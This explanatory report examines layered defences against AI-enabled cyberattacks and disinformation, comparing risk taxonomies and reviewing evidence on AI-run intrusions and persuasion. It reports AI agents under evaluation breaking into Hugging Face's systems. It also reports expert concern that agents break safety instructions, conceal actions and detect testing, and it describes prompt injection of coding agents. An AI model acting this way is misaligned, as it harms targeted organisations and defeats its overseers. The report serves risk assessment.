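# Defence-in-depth against large-scale AI risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks

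## The risks in the global assessments and the meaning of "systemic"

Defence-in-depth is the use of several safeguards, or layers, against the same harm, as independent of one another as possible, so that the failure of one should not be enough for serious harm. The idea comes from nuclear engineering and is common in computer security. Researchers and governments now apply it to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including AI-assisted cyberattacks and disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Every safeguard against these risks has known weaknesses. A model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes complies, a filter misses a disguised request, or an administrator leaves a software flaw unpatched.

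The layers of defence in a nuclear power station follow the course of an accident. In 1996, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels: preventing abnormal operation, detecting and correcting it when it occurs, controlling the accidents that the designers foresaw, limiting severe accidents that go beyond the design, and protecting people from any radioactive material that escapes. More than half of these levels apply after prevention has failed. Designers also try to keep a single cause, such as a flood or a loss of power, from disabling several levels at once.

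The best-known picture of defence-in-depth is the British psychologist James Reason's row of slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness. In Reason's account the holes open, close and move. Some come from mistakes by the people at the controls, others from decisions that designers or managers made long before, and an accident happens when the holes momentarily line up. The comparison has limits for AI because Reason based it on accidents, in which nobody was searching for the holes, whereas an attacker does search for them.

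The AI in question is mostly general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and code or producing images. Some of these are open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody monitors them. A layer of defence that depends on monitoring users' requests therefore does not cover copies that people run on their own computers.

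Other layers do not involve the model. Societal resilience, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is how well a society's systems can resist a harmful shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to it. A hospital facing ransomware, an attack that locks an organisation's files until it pays, may resist the attack if its software is up to date. It absorbs the attack if it can run its wards on paper for three days, recovers if it has clean backups, and adapts if it changes its suppliers and drills afterwards. Bengio and colleagues regard resilience as important because earlier measures will probably fail to prevent some incidents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on resilience, with parts on monitoring the AI ecosystem, on responding to incidents, and on infrastructure for AI agents, the systems that plan and act with little human supervision.

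### The two assessments

Much of this vocabulary comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments mandated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat. The second edition had a writing team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed.

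Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers considered the comments but kept full discretion over the text. The government nominees gave only technical feedback, and their participation is not an endorsement. The list of nominating states includes China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States, although many researchers at American universities took part.

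The other assessment comes from the United Nations. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, by resolution 79/325. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the proposal for the panel came from an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity. They first met in March 2026. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report*, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

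Three months is a short time to write a survey that ranges from diabetic retinopathy to cyberattacks, and the text shows signs of haste. The panel claims a "broad consensus" but adds that no member need endorse every point. It describes no outside review like the International Report's, and presents the document as a baseline for later consultation with external experts. It has promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which is a real gap for cyber defence because armed forces are among the more capable attackers that a defender may have to plan for.

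Neither the International Report nor the UN panel is meant to tell governments what to do. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but its members call a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required", which is hard to read as anything but advice. The International Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It finds that layering safeguards makes systems more robust, but does not judge whether layers are sufficient or whether halting AI development would be better.

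The two assessments are also not independent of each other. Bengio chairs the International Report and co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the report and are members of the panel. The panel also cites the report on several important points, including alignment (whether AI behaviour matches human goals) and the difficulty of acting before evidence is in. Agreement between the two is still evidence, but weaker than if two separate groups had started from scratch.

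### Three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by the way in which harm comes about, and use three classes.

*Malicious use* covers deliberate attempts to cause harm with AI. The entries are AI-generated content in crime (scams, fraud, blackmail, intimate images made without consent), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

*Malfunctions* covers two kinds of failure in the system itself. The first is unreliability, which includes fabricated information, faulty code and misleading advice. The second is loss of control, defined as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

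*Systemic risks* result from the wide deployment of capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. This class has only two entries, the effects on labour markets and the effects on human autonomy. The effects on autonomy include weaker critical thinking, "automation bias" (people's tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny) and dependence on companion chatbots.

The International Report does not class cyberattacks or influence operations (organised and usually covert campaigns to change what a public believes or does) as systemic risks. The classification does not depend on size, although some readers take "systemic" to mean "very large". An attack that shut down a country's electricity would be malicious use, as would an engineered epidemic, while a slow decline in junior writing jobs is systemic even if it turns out to be small.

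The strength of the evidence varies between entries, and this variation does not follow the classes either. The assessment describes the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. For manipulation, it reports persuasive effects in experiments and real-world use that is documented but not yet widespread. Much of its evidence on future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

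The first edition had a longer list, with six systemic risks: labour markets, a global divide in AI research and development, market concentration with single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement. It also listed bias among the malfunctions. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. The missing entries reflect this narrower scope, not a finding that privacy or bias had stopped being a problem.

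The International Report no longer has a separate section on single points of failure, although they matter a good deal for layered defence. If hospitals, banks and ministries all rely on the same few models or cloud providers, one flaw can affect all of them, and layers that look separate share a weakness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the three largest suppliers hold over 60% of the world market both in cloud services and in access to large AI models through programming interfaces. It treats this concentration mainly as a matter of economic and political power and says little about common points of failure.

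Malicious use and systemic risk also overlap more than their separate headings suggest. People who are used to accepting whatever a chatbot tells them are probably easier targets for deliberate deception. If so, the systemic harm of weaker scrutiny makes malicious influence operations more effective, and a defender who works on only one of these problems will underestimate both.

### "Systemic" in European law

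The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines systemic risk differently, as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and can spread at scale along the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues warn of the difference in a footnote, where they summarise the EU sense as "risks of large-scale harm".

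Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The International Report would class three of these four risks as malicious use and the fourth, loss of control, as a malfunction, so none would be systemic. Labour-market disruption, the report's clearest example of a systemic risk, is not on the Code's list. Developers who sign the Code also undertake to look for further systemic risks, but they must always consider these four.

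The EU's definition of "systemic" does depend on scale. Under it, cyber offence means help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure, and harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A convincing scam email to one pensioner is a crime and falls under malicious use in the International Report, but it is not a systemic risk under EU law.

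The EU definition also ties systemic risk to models with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. This approach suits cyber offence fairly well, as long as the most dangerous attacks need the most capable models, but it suits manipulation less well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that developers can fine-tune even small open-source models to be as persuasive as frontier ones. If that is right, a large influence operation could run entirely on models that the "systemic" label does not cover, and whose developers do not have the legal duties that come with it.

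### The UN panel and China's framework

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI groups its findings, including opportunities, under seven domains rather than sorting risks by cause, and the same danger can appear in several domains. Cyberattacks come mainly under security, where the panel distinguishes three roles for AI: a tool for harmful operations, a target of attack, and an amplifier of existing threats. The second role is easy to overlook. An organisation that installs an AI coding agent to strengthen its software also gives attackers a new target, because they can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in the documents it reads.

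Disinformation appears under security as well, but the panel covers it mainly under human rights, information and democracy. There the panel is concerned about the erosion of a "shared reality", meaning the accepted facts on which public trust, social cohesion and democratic debate depend. It names three mechanisms. *Epistemic erosion* is the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The *liar's dividend* is the advantage dishonest people gain from the mere existence of deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), which makes real evidence easier to deny. *Synthetic consensus* is AI-generated content in such quantity that it creates a false impression of wide public agreement.

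Of the three, only synthetic consensus needs a campaign. The liar's dividend doesn't even need a fake. A politician can claim that a genuine recording was made by a machine, and the claim is plausible because other people have made fakes for other purposes. The International Report's heading of malicious use suits the campaign, while the panel's language suits the cumulative effect on the public of many campaigns and a good deal of careless or commercial content. The panel acknowledges that the path from individual encounters with AI to effects on a whole society is poorly understood, which is a weak point in its account. Shared reality is a useful name for what is at stake, but nobody yet has a good measure of how much of it has been lost.

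The members also use the word "systemic", but they don't define it. They apply it to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, and to the miscoordination, conflict and collusion that may arise when many AI agents interact. Neither use matches the EU's. The first is close to the International Report's, since it concerns a design fault that causes harm through mass use. The second concerns systems in the engineering sense.

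China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by a national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2025, separates risks inherent in the technology (flaws in models, data and systems), risks in its application, and risks that follow indirectly from its application. Cyberattacks and the manipulation of opinion belong to the second group. Effects on employment and social ethics belong to the third, which is the closest Chinese equivalent to what Bengio and colleagues call "systemic" risks.

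| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Cyberattacks | Disinformation | "Systemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | How harm arises | Malicious use | Malicious use | Effects of wide deployment: jobs, human autonomy |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Scale of harm and capability of the model | Systemic, if large-scale | Systemic, if it amounts to large-scale manipulation | Large-scale harm from the most capable models |
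| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Seven subject domains | Security | Information and democracy; also security | No definition; applied to sycophancy and interacting agents |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Closeness to the technology | Application risk | Application risk | Not a class; "derived" risks are the nearest |

The sentence "global assessments recommend defence-in-depth against systemic risks like cyberattacks and disinformation" therefore contains two errors. The assessments make no recommendations, and the one that defines "systemic" puts both risks in another class, so "large-scale" is the safer adjective.

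### What the classes mean for a defender

Risks with different causes need different defences. Malicious use involves an adversary who adapts. If a developer blocks one way of phrasing a harmful request, people look for another, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a game of cat and mouse between developers and attackers. A safeguard's success rate against last year's attacks is therefore a poor guide to its success against next year's. But an adversary also has to take several steps, such as opening an account, sending requests, breaking into a network, posting the material and collecting the money, and defenders can add a layer of protection at each one.

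Diffuse harm has no such sequence, so there is no single point at which to block it. When millions of people rely on chatbots a little too much, no single conversation is an attack, and a monitor looking for abuse would find ordinary customers. Changing how systems work for everybody can help, together with the absorbing and adapting parts of resilience, but these tend to be slow. The same applies to the liar's dividend, because the public will still know that fakes exist after a platform removes a fake recording.

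In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions that researchers had long warned about met in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The event had the effects of a cyberattack, but on the panel's account its cause was a malfunction, so it has no obvious single place in any of the schemes in the table. It also cast doubt on the earlier view that layered defences could handle malfunctions easily because a faulty system does not study the safeguards. Defenders who assumed that a human attacker was behind every intrusion would have looked for the wrong thing.

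The panel first attributes the breach to missing basic cybersecurity practices. But its members also think that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. They leave open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that understand them and plan around them. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, says that layered safeguards, incident reporting and independent scrutiny have helped aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage high-risk systems, but may not be enough for more capable agents. This is an expert judgement based on one incident and the surrounding research, not a measurement of how layers perform. It does show that the analogy with nuclear safety and the Swiss cheese model is weakest when agents can understand safeguards and plan around them.

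### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments return to a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change fast, while evidence about their risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between how a system performs in tests and how it behaves in real use, so testing before release does not solve the problem. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which widens the gap.

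In its summary of the dilemma, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses that by the time evidence exists it may be too late, and says less about the harm from acting on a mistaken view. Policymakers need to consider both risks. A rule that forces every developer to adopt a filter that does not work wastes money and attention, and may persuade people that a layer of defence exists when it does not.

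Assessments of loss of control can date quickly. The International Report of February 2026, which relied on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose co-chair Yoshua Bengio also worked on the International Report, announced that the conditions for loss of control had come together. The difference comes partly from new evidence and partly from a much broader definition, so a government that waited those seven months for the two to agree would have been waiting partly on a difference in wording. The International Report's term implies that there is no clear path back to control, while the panel's covers any situation in which humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach could meet the panel's definition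 without meeting the International Report's, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

The dilemma applies to defences as well as threats. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to corporate codes of ethics, and finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Anyone assembling a layered defence is therefore uncertain how well the available safeguards work and how large the threats are.

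The dilemma is more serious for some layers than for others, however. Tested backups and prompt software updates are worth their cost as protection against ordinary criminals, whatever AI turns out to add, so there is little risk of adopting them too early. That risk is much greater for measures that are expensive, hard to reverse and useful only if a particular forecast comes true. Whether to adopt those measures depends on how much AI has already changed the work of attackers and propagandists.

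## Measuring what AI adds to cyberattacks and disinformation

Cyberattacks and disinformation existed before AI, so defenders need to know how many attacks succeed because of AI that would otherwise have failed or never begun, and how many people believe something false because of it. Nobody can observe this directly, because it would require comparing the real world with one in which attackers lack AI. Investigators can look for AI in real operations, but this shows only that attackers use it, not how much it helps. Researchers can measure an effect in controlled experiments, but only under artificial conditions. Most of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from real operations, while most of the evidence on disinformation comes from experiments.

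### Where AI helps in a cyberattack

In a typical intrusion, attackers choose a target and study it, find a weakness, write or buy code that exploits it, break in, secure their access, and then steal data, lock files or destroy systems. Bengio and colleagues find that AI can help at several of these stages, though not equally.

Researching a target used to take slow clerical work. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a quarterly survey of how hackers use AI, describes attackers who asked models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. With such a map, they can send a tailored phishing message (one that tricks its reader into giving away access) to an employee with administrator rights. One attacker tried to learn the make and model of a particular person's computer.

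The evidence is strongest for finding flaws in software. In a contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. Criminals can use AI this way too. In May 2026 Google's analysts described a group that planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The analysts believe the group used AI both to find the flaw and to develop a way to exploit it. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Conventional scanners look for crashes and mishandled input, whereas this flaw came from an exception the developer had written that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Language models are good at noticing such contradictions because they can read code for what it is meant to do. The analysts told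 the vendor about the flaw, and this may have prevented the attack.

Attackers also use AI to write and disguise malicious code. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one program, used against Ukrainian organisations, that checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently because a model had padded it with harmless-looking activity. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, uses AI during the attack itself. It sends a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Bengio and colleagues regard this dependence on an outside service as a weakness, since the provider can close the attacker's account. PROMPTSPY's makers seem to have expected that, because they can replace the account keys remotely while the program is running.

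Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has mainly made existing methods of attack faster or larger in scale, and has seldom created new ones. That can still change who is able to attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), thinks state-backed groups keep their edge in long, sophisticated operations, while smaller criminal groups can now do cheaply what they once needed a specialist for. If Costello is right, AI adds most to the abilities of these smaller groups, which include many more potential attackers.

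### The November 2025 intrusion campaign

The best-known estimate of AI's share of the work in a cyberattack comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes suspicious activity that the company's staff noticed in mid-September 2025. The intruders had used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

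If human labour were the only limit on the number of intrusions, the estimate would imply a large increase. A team that does 20% of its former work per target could attack five times as many targets, and a team that does 10% could attack ten times as many. These figures are upper bounds because somebody must still choose the targets and use the stolen data. An agency that has to translate and read stolen documents, for example, may be limited by how quickly it can read them.

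The percentage also depends on what counts as work. Scanning software sent out thousands of probes automatically well before language models existed, so a high degree of automation does not by itself measure what AI added. Anthropic based the figure on its own investigation, and cybersecurity critics soon questioned it, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The evidence better supports the qualitative finding that a capable attacker handed a commercial AI agent most stages of a real espionage campaign, and that the agent carried them out well enough for the attacker to continue.

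### Attacks without a human operator

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, wrote that nobody had yet reported a real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. They attributed this to AI systems' difficulty with long sequences of steps. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

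That statement is now out of date, although it held for a few months. In April 2026 Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, was still describing fully agentic attacks on a mass scale as something not yet widely seen, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*. The reports began in the summer:

- In July the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation that it named JADEPUFFER. An AI agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data with nobody steering it, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026).
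- In August came an account of an autonomous attack on Taiwan with open-source tools and eight AI models, which TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls a world first.
- In October the security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns, some autonomous and some only assisted by AI. One of them, the subject of The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), used dozens of agents at once.
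- In November Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end.

These do not include the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which no outside attacker had sent.

Google's case shows most clearly what the AI did. Its analysts found a system they call exploit_agent on a server whose code contained comments in Russian. The system continually compares the code of popular web software before and after each security update. The update changes the lines that contained the flaw, so the comparison shows where it was. Language models then analyse the change and write an exploit, which the system launches without human approval. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

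Several parties have claimed a "first", but the claims conflict less than they appear to because they cover different parts of an attack. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first example "that we identified" of an attacker automating the discovery of a flaw, the writing of the exploit and the break-in, which are the early stages of an attack. The investigators also found scripts for exploring a compromised system, guessing passwords and installing remote-control programs. Sysdig's case runs from the breach to the encryption of files, so it covers the later stages too.

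People are still involved in these operations, but they no longer need to direct each step. In the Google case, a configuration file contained instructions for entering the keys for paid AI services, so a person had to set the system up and presumably chose its purpose.

The new tools also have limits. They leave conspicuous traces for investigators because their makers have favoured speed over stealth. After the developers of PHP, a language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting AI-made attack code would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks that can succeed.

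### Why a rise in attacks does not measure AI's effect

Suppose reported attacks rise by a third in the year criminals adopt AI. AI may have caused the rise, but defenders may also have become better at detecting attacks, or one gang's profits may have attracted imitators. To separate these causes, an analyst would need a comparable group of attackers without AI, and no such group is available.

For each type of attack, Bengio and colleagues report the trend between 2024 and 2025 and judge AI's likely role in it. They take the trends mostly from security companies and government agencies.

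| Activity | Trend | AI's likely contribution, according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Sustained at a high level | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and credentials | Data taken by ten large ransomware families up 92.7%; attempts to steal credentials up 23% | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
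| Developing attacks and turning flaws into weapons | Criminals exploit newly disclosed flaws faster | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

The steepest increase in the table is in stolen data, where Bengio and colleagues think AI mattered least. Ranking the threats by the size of their increase would therefore almost reverse their order by AI's influence. Even the "very likely" for phishing rests on two observations, that the task is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources have seen attackers use AI for it. Those are good grounds for believing that AI contributed something, but they don't show how much of the 32% is due to AI.

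More recent figures have the same difficulty. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The August count is nearly triple the 2025 average, which fits the evidence that AI is good at finding flaws. But it covers only one month, and investigators who use AI may now recognise attacks they would once have missed. The count also doesn't measure the threat from exploit_agent, which attacks flaws that the vendor has already fixed.

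The speed of attacks may be a better indicator of what AI adds than their number. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the interval between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a separate case in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. A tool that compares patches automatically should speed up exploitation, so the observed change is consistent with a known mechanism. This doesn't prove that such tools caused the change, because nobody knows how many of the fast attacks in 2025 used them.

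Investigators also see only part of the misuse of AI, so the known cases undercount it. An AI company can observe misuse on its own servers, but not misuse of open-weight models running elsewhere. Other investigators have to rely on attackers' carelessness. Google's analysts recognised the use of AI in the May zero-day partly because the code contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted. John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst for threat intelligence, said in September that one can now assume every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If so, measuring its effect will become even harder, because no attackers without AI will be left for comparison.

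Laboratory tests of hacking skill give only a partial measure of what AI adds to cyberattacks. In Anthropic's evaluations, cyber capabilities doubled in six months in 2025, which is a useful warning of what is coming. But most tests examine one skill at a time, and Bengio and colleagues point out that results from tests where a model can read a program's source code do not carry over reliably to targets whose code is hidden. Tests can also understate the danger if testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, as has happened when outsiders later got better performance from a model than its developer had.

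### The warnings of late 2026

Warnings from industry and intelligence leaders have nevertheless become more urgent. On 27 August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter describing a "limited window" for strengthening cyber defences. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI* (2026), organisations from hospitals to technology firms could soon be at risk. In December the head of a British intelligence service warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and told the world to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead". SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) adds that she urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions.

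Both warnings are forecasts, and neither measures AI's effect on the number or severity of attacks. Several of the companies behind the letter sell the AI models, and some also sell protection, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They also have a view of the newest systems that outsiders lack. The intelligence chief may know of attacks that are not public, so her judgement deserves weight, but nobody outside government can check it.

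Claims of a turning point need more caution. Anthropic argued in 2025 that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", and Google used the same phrase in November 2026. Two months earlier, SecurityBrief Asia reported, Google's analysts had said that the trend was developing gradually, not in a single dramatic leap. The record fits the gradual description better. AI did parts of an attack in 2024 and most of one in late 2025, and by the second half of 2026 it could carry one out unattended.

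### What the persuasion experiments measured

Research on disinformation begins from the other end, with a direct measurement of effect. In a typical experiment people state how far they agree with a claim. They then read a text written by AI or hold a conversation with a chatbot, and state their agreement again. The researchers report the change in percentage points. Bengio and colleagues collected a representative sample of such studies, including these:

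| Subject | Participants | Format | Change after AI content | Change after human content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues | 76,977 | Conversation | 12 points | Not measured |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Fixed text | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Fixed text | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | Conversation | 17 points | 9 points |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Conversation of three turns | 16.5 points less belief | Not measured |

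The studies measured their effects in different ways, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The higher figure for propaganda texts (21.2, against 12 for conversations) is not evidence that they work better. The comparison within a row is more useful, since the last column comes closest to what AI *adds*.

For fixed text, AI adds very little persuasive power per reader. In the propaganda study, the AI versions did slightly worse than human-written material from real covert campaigns. On policy issues, AI was ahead by one point. A propagandist who replaces writers with a model gets articles of about the same strength at a much lower cost. That is a real advantage only if a shortage of writers was limiting the campaign.

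AI may add more in conversation. In the trivia study, where participants had a financial incentive, chatbots moved people's answers nearly twice as far as human partners did. The largest experiment, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), had no human comparison, so its 12 points are the whole effect of talking to the AI, not the gain over a human persuader. But no campaign could afford to hire a patient, well-informed person to argue with each of a million voters. If a campaign's realistic alternative is a leaflet, the gain from AI is how much more a conversation with it persuades voters than the leaflet would.

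Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 17 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.8 points. On that trend, a model trained with a thousand times the computing power would gain about 5.4 points, so scale alone would increase persuasion slowly while training costs rose rapidly.

Other ways of making a model more persuasive take less computing power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that further training after a model's main training raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that changing its instructions added another 27%. These increases are relative, so for a model that moves opinion by eight points, 51% is about four points more. Getting the same gain from computing power alone would take nearly 200 times as much of it. Since such tuning also works on small open-source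 models, limiting model size would do little to keep propagandists from using persuasive AI.

The panel also cites a larger shift, of up to 25 points, among opposition voters who talked to a model optimised for persuasion. That is the upper end of what one specially prepared model achieved in a laboratory, so it isn't a sound estimate for ordinary chatbots. More troublingly, raters judged between 15 and 40% of the claims from optimised models to be probable misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. A developer who trains a model only to win arguments may therefore unintentionally produce one that misleads people.

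### How much AI-made disinformation is in circulation

Evidence from outside the laboratory is far less dramatic. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little sign that people widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading is classed as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues draw on both findings in judging that the use of AI in influence operations is not yet widespread.

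Those findings date from 2025 or earlier, but Google's later observations agree with them. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political satire and other material. Its analysts had not found the content made with Google's tool in circulation, and they saw no "breakthrough capabilities". They also found videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that apparently used cloned voices to impersonate real journalists. The campaign had faked the branding of news organisations for years, so the cloned voices improved an existing technique.

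The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites another partial count, in which researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries, or about two per country, between July 2023 and July 2024, a period with an unusual number of elections. A single fake can still matter if it arrives at the right moment. The panel's example is a set of automated calls that used the cloned voice of a sitting head of state to urge people not to vote in a primary election. Whether any such fake changed a result is disputed. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference, but how much a platform's amplification of one candidate contributed is still contested, and such amplification is a separate issue from AI-generated content.

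The 1% figure is a poor guide to the total because a post is counted only if someone flags it as misleading and then recognises it as the work of AI. Checkers can easily spot a crude fake image, but they may neither flag nor recognise a thousand plausible comments in slightly different words, and they will not see a private conversation with a chatbot. If checkers recognised only one AI-made post in ten, the true share would be nearer 10%. Nobody knows the right correction, so the figure is better evidence that recognisable fakes are a small part of the problem than that AI-made disinformation is rare.

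### From the laboratory to the public

A message can move opinion by 12 points in an experiment yet have little detectable effect outside it. The simplest explanation is attention. Researchers recruit people to read a text or finish a conversation, while a propagandist has to find an audience and hold it. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, so AI lowers what is often the smaller expense. If a campaign had the full 12-point effect on everyone it reached but reached only one voter in a hundred, average agreement across the electorate would move by 0.12 points, too little for most polls to detect.

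The setting also matters, because participants in an experiment usually hear one side and risk nothing by changing an answer on a scale. In ordinary life, people hear competing arguments and can lose money or friends by giving up a belief. Agreeing with a claim in an experiment also does not mean that someone will vote accordingly. However, not every effect is short-lived, since the reduced belief in conspiracy theories was still present two months later.

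A study of complaints to companies supports the view that attention is the main obstacle. The study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, estimated that complaints written with AI were nine percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves. Complaints departments have to read what they receive, so the writers don't face the usual problem of reaching an audience, and AI's persuasive advantage seems to survive outside the laboratory.

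Laboratory effects would therefore be most likely to carry over where people already give AI their attention. The UN panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. They start the conversations themselves, often about something that matters to them, and Bengio and colleagues find that longer and more personal exchanges are more persuasive. The effect of tailoring messages to a person's profile is less certain, with some studies finding about three points and others almost nothing. Anyone who can influence what a popular assistant tells its users can reach them without buying an audience.

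A government might do this without any access to the company. The panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, which suggests that state propaganda can enter a model through its training data. The study found a correlation and did not show that any government had planned it. But a successful campaign of this kind would have no distribution costs and would not appear in counts of flagged posts, so it would be hard to detect in the existing field evidence.

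### Which threat is better evidenced

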